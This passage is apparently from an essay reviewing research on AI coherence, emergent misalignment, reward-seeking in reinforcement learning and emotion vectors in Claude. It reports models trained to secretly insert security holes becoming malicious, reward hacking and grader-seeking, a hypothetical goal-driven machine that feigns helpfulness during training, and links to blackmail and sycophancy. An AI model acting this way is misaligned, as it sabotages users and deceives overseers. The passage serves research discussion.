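The trend was clearer in an artificial task, where researchers trained networks of different sizes to imitate, step by step, a program that finds the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Larger networks learned the correct goal faster than they learned to pursue it consistently. A very capable AI might similarly have the right goal but fail to pursue it consistently, so the researchers expect failures that look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a bad goal.

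They also report a survey in which one group of people ranked various AI models, animals, famous people and organisations by intelligence, and another group ranked them by coherence. Those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. I doubt this tells us much about machines, because a simple animal has far fewer ways to contradict itself than a person does.

Error-incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so it can rise even as the total error falls. If a small model has a bias² of 5 and a variance of 5, and a larger one has a bias² of 1 and a variance of 3, the larger model is more accurate and more consistent, but its error-incoherence is 75%, compared with 50% for the small model.

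Most of the tests also had known right answers. A model that always picks the same wrong answer to a chemistry question has a misconception about chemistry, not a harmful goal. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that the pattern could change if developers rewarded the wrong thing. More capable models would then pursue the wrong target more reliably, as in reward hacking, and consistent errors would make up most of their total error.

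Erratic behaviour may also be easier to correct than a bad goal. When the researchers averaged several answers from OpenAI's o4-mini, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, while the bias stayed the same. A machine could use this method to check a calculation, but not for an irreversible action such as demolishing a building.

### Can both findings be true?

Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models have more consistent preferences, while Hägele and colleagues found that larger models are sometimes more erratic when they fail. These findings are compatible because they concern different kinds of behaviour. A model can choose between a parrot and property rights with a single letter, but it may need hundreds of steps to repair a program, and a small slip at any step can affect later ones. Hägele and colleagues also found that larger models were more coherent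 on short, easy questions.

The methods also differ. Mazeika and colleagues combined many answers to estimate each preference, which averages out much of the randomness that Hägele and colleagues wanted to measure. A system may have consistent preferences and still fail to act on them reliably.

So stable preferences do not guarantee instrumental rationality over a long task. But a superintelligence would have to be mostly free of this weakness, because otherwise people would outperform it on long tasks. As developers make models better at long tasks, they will presumably have to make them steadier, and a steadier model would pursue any goal more effectively, whether good or bad.

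### Emergent misalignment

Changing one of a model's values can disturb others, which suggests that they are not separate modules. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on examples in which an assistant put security holes into computer code without telling the user. Afterwards, the model sometimes gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as saying that AIs should enslave people. The same kind of code did not have this broad effect when the users in the examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a class on computer security.

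The comparison suggests that the model learned both to write bad code and something about the sort of assistant that would secretly sabotage a user's work, and then behaved like that assistant in other situations. Researchers call this emergent misalignment because the broader bad behaviour emerges from narrow training that did not include it.

The effect is broad, but some questions draw much worse answers than others. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) investigated three possible sources of this variation.

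First, they varied the learning schedule for one narrow task to look for a version of the model that had learned the task equally well but remained better behaved in general. They found no strong example. Such a version may still exist, but the result suggests that ordinary training does not easily produce one.

The internal activity that a question produced in a model before the narrow training helped predict how misaligned the model's answer to that question would be afterwards. The unevenness therefore seems to depend partly on connections the model had already formed.

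Finally, they compared the model's internal activity before and after the training. The changes on the narrow task overlapped substantially with those on the unrelated questions. We would expect much less overlap if separate modules handled programming and moral advice.

This counts against the view that a mind is made of independent parts, and partly supports Taylor's suggestion that we cannot freely combine intelligence with any goal. An engineer who tried to give a language model one peculiar aim might accidentally change many of its other tendencies.

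But emergent misalignment counts just as much against the hope that ability will secure good values. The model had already learned an enormous amount about people and ethics, yet a small amount of further training made it malicious in some conversations, and this didn't require making it less intelligent first. The experiments show that a model's values are tied to one another, but they don't show that those values are tied to its intelligence.

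Good behaviour may spread in the same way. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) tried to reproduce an OpenAI study in which reinforcement learning on traits such as truthfulness improved models' behaviour much more widely. They trained GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model, for 100 steps, with 32 prompts per step and 16 attempts per prompt. The model behaved better in kinds of situations the training had not covered, and it was harder to corrupt with instructions to play a bad character.

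The results were much weaker on other models. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their artificial training examples were not good enough for those models, and that newer models had less room to improve. Their results give some reason to hope that developers can teach good values efficiently, but not enough reason to rely on this method.

### Which traits does training favour?

Developers usually choose what to reward, but don't directly choose why a model produces the rewarded behavior. A model might solve a programming problem because it has learned a useful trick, because it has the goal of helping the user, or because it has worked out what the grader will accept. All three earn the same reward if they lead to the same program.

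Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, offers a mathematical framework called Trait Selection Decomposition for studying which of these traits spread. It measures the different pressures in reinforcement learning that make a trait more or less common.

More varied training may be one such pressure. *Physics of RL* proposes that it makes a model more likely to start seeking reward. If training has 1,000 rounds split evenly among ten kinds of task, a trick that works on only one kind can earn a reward in 100 rounds. With 1,000 kinds of task, it can earn a reward in only one. A general strategy, such as working out what the grader rewards, can earn a reward in all 1,000 rounds either way. Even if the model rarely uses this strategy at first, it may eventually overtake the specialised tricks.

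*Physics of RL* uses a mathematical toy model to study when reasoning about reward takes over during training. In the model, the less likely a system is to reason about reward at first, the more varied its training must be before such reasoning takes over. The boundary at which this happens is nearly a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales, so sufficiently varied training can make up for a very low starting probability.

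The same reasoning could favour much better traits, such as wanting to help the user, which is also a general strategy that can earn a reward on every task. Variety in tasks by itself gives reward-seeking an advantage over narrow tricks, but not over helpfulness. Reward-seeking gains an advantage over helpfulness when the grader rewards something users would not want, so the grader's accuracy matters a great deal.

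The evidence from real models is mixed. Højmark and colleagues found that later versions of o3 sided more with the grader. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied the same method to Olmo 3, an open model whose developers released versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no such effect. Differences in the models or in the variety of their training might explain the different results, but nobody has established which. Reward-seeking is therefore a possible but not inevitable result of reinforcement learning.

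None of this research suggests that training would tend to give a machine the goal of making paperclips. When a developer rewards success on thousands of tasks, training is unlikely to favour a goal that helps on only a few. The exception would be a machine that already had the paperclip goal and pretended to be helpful to earn rewards on every task, since it would behave the same as a helpful machine during training.

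### Emotion concepts in Claude

To find a way to recognise functional emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic's researchers listed 171 words for emotions. For each word, they had Claude write about 1,200 short stories in which a character felt that emotion. They then recorded Claude's internal activity, a long list of numbers, as it processed the stories.

For each emotion, they averaged the activity over its stories and subtracted the average for all the emotions. They call the result an emotion vector. If the activity consisted of only three numbers, the average for "desperate" might be (5, 2, 7) and the overall average (3, 2, 4), so the vector for "desperate" would be (2, 0, 3). They also removed patterns that were common in unemotional text to make the vectors cleaner.

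The vectors responded to the meaning of a situation as well as to emotional words. A message from someone who had lost their savings and received an eviction notice activated the "desperate" vector, although the message did not contain that word. The researchers tried 12 such messages, on subjects ranging from a dead dog to a daughter's first steps, and all of them activated the "loving" vector. This may reflect Claude's tendency to respond with sympathy.

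A pattern that responds to sad stories might only help Claude to recognise sadness, without Claude being sad itself. So the researchers tested whether the vectors affected what Claude preferred. They asked Claude to choose between pairs of activities from a list of 64, and used its choices to give each activity an Elo score, the kind of rating used in chess. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2,465, formatting data into tables scored 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people of their savings scored 583.

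Claude tended to prefer activities that activated the "blissful" vector (a correlation of 0.71) and to avoid those that activated "hostile" (−0.74). The researchers also added a vector to Claude's internal activity while it processed half of the activities. Adding "blissful" raised the scores of those activities by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that had been level with another would then be preferred about 77% of the time with "blissful" added and 15% with "hostile" added.

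Anthropic's researchers repeated this with 35 emotion vectors. The more closely a vector had matched Claude's preferences, the more adding it changed them (a correlation of 0.85). They also report that emotion vectors affect how often Claude engages in reward hacking, blackmail and sycophancy (flattering users or agreeing with them too readily).

These experiments show that the vectors help cause Claude's choices. That is stronger evidence of functional emotions than an emotional tone, since a model can write a sad sentence without having any state that affects its decisions. But adding the "hostile" vector to an activity might make the activity itself seem hostile, rather than put Claude in a hostile mood. We would also expect a person to avoid an activity described more unpleasantly.

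The vectors also differ from human emotions in how long they last and whose emotion they represent. A frightened person's heart may race for several minutes, whereas Claude's vectors mostly track the emotion relevant at one point in a text, whether it belongs to Claude, the user or a fictional character. Anthropic found no evidence of a lasting pattern of activity that represents Claude's own mood, although Claude can recover the relevant emotion from earlier parts of a conversation. Goldenberg and Gross, who require an emotion to reorganise a whole system, could reasonably argue that these vectors do not amount to emotions.

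The experiments could not have detected whether Claude feels anything. Adding a vector shows only what effects it has, and a state could have the same effects with or without a feeling.

The preference experiments also do not show whether Claude needs these states to think well. Damasio's patients made worse decisions after their injuries. In a comparable experiment, researchers would remove the emotion vectors and measure whether Claude became worse at planning. Anthropic studied only one model, so we cannot tell from its results whether functional emotions become stronger or more complex as models become more capable. Researchers have, however, compared preferences across many models.

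### Did the models just learn this from us?

All these language models learned from human writing, which is full of preferences, emotions and moral judgements, so a sceptic can say that the experiments show what people are like rather than what intelligence requires.

Anthropic's explanation of its results supports the sceptic. A model that predicts human writing has to predict what people will do, and representing emotions helps because a desperate character makes different choices from a calm one. Developers then train the model to play an assistant, which, according to Anthropic, pushes it to act like a character with human traits. A mind trained differently might not have these reasons to represent emotions. Stanford University's Luo Lab also considers it debatable whether emotional computations in a language model can teach us about those in biological brains.

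The growing similarity of models' preferences has the same weakness. Mazeika and colleagues suggest that preferences converge because the models are trained on overlapping text. Larger models learn more from that text, so their preferences could become more alike even if intelligence had no effect on values. The researchers also retrained a model to match the preferences of a simulated assembly of American citizens, which reduced its political bias even in new situations. If developers can change a model's preferences this way, its intelligence has not fixed them.

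The sceptic's objection is strongest against Mitchell's broader claim. Finding emotions in machines that learned from emotional beings is not enough to show that every intelligent mind needs them, because human text can explain why a model has something like an emotion. But a generally intelligent language model with no functional emotions would be a counterexample to the inseparability claim, whatever it had learned from.

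A better test would vary the training and keep the ability the same. Researchers could train one model on ordinary text and another on text without emotional language, then compare how well they planned. Removing emotion from human writing would be difficult, because even repair manuals may include advice about frustration. Researchers could also look for functional emotions in agents that learned entirely by trial and error. AlphaZero learned without human examples, but it plays only board games, so its success is weak evidence about general intelligence.

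However, the human origin of the data is much less of a problem for predictions about actual systems. Companies train their most capable models on human writing, and a superintelligence built the same way would probably start with a detailed understanding of human values and some humanlike tendencies.

It is unclear how much of this inheritance would survive. Developers also train models by reinforcement learning, which rewards results rather than resemblance to people. Emergent misalignment shows that a little further training can make a model behave more like the worse characters in human writing, as well as the better ones. A system that learned mostly from its own successes might gradually lose human habits that did not help it succeed, and nobody has yet measured how quickly that would happen.
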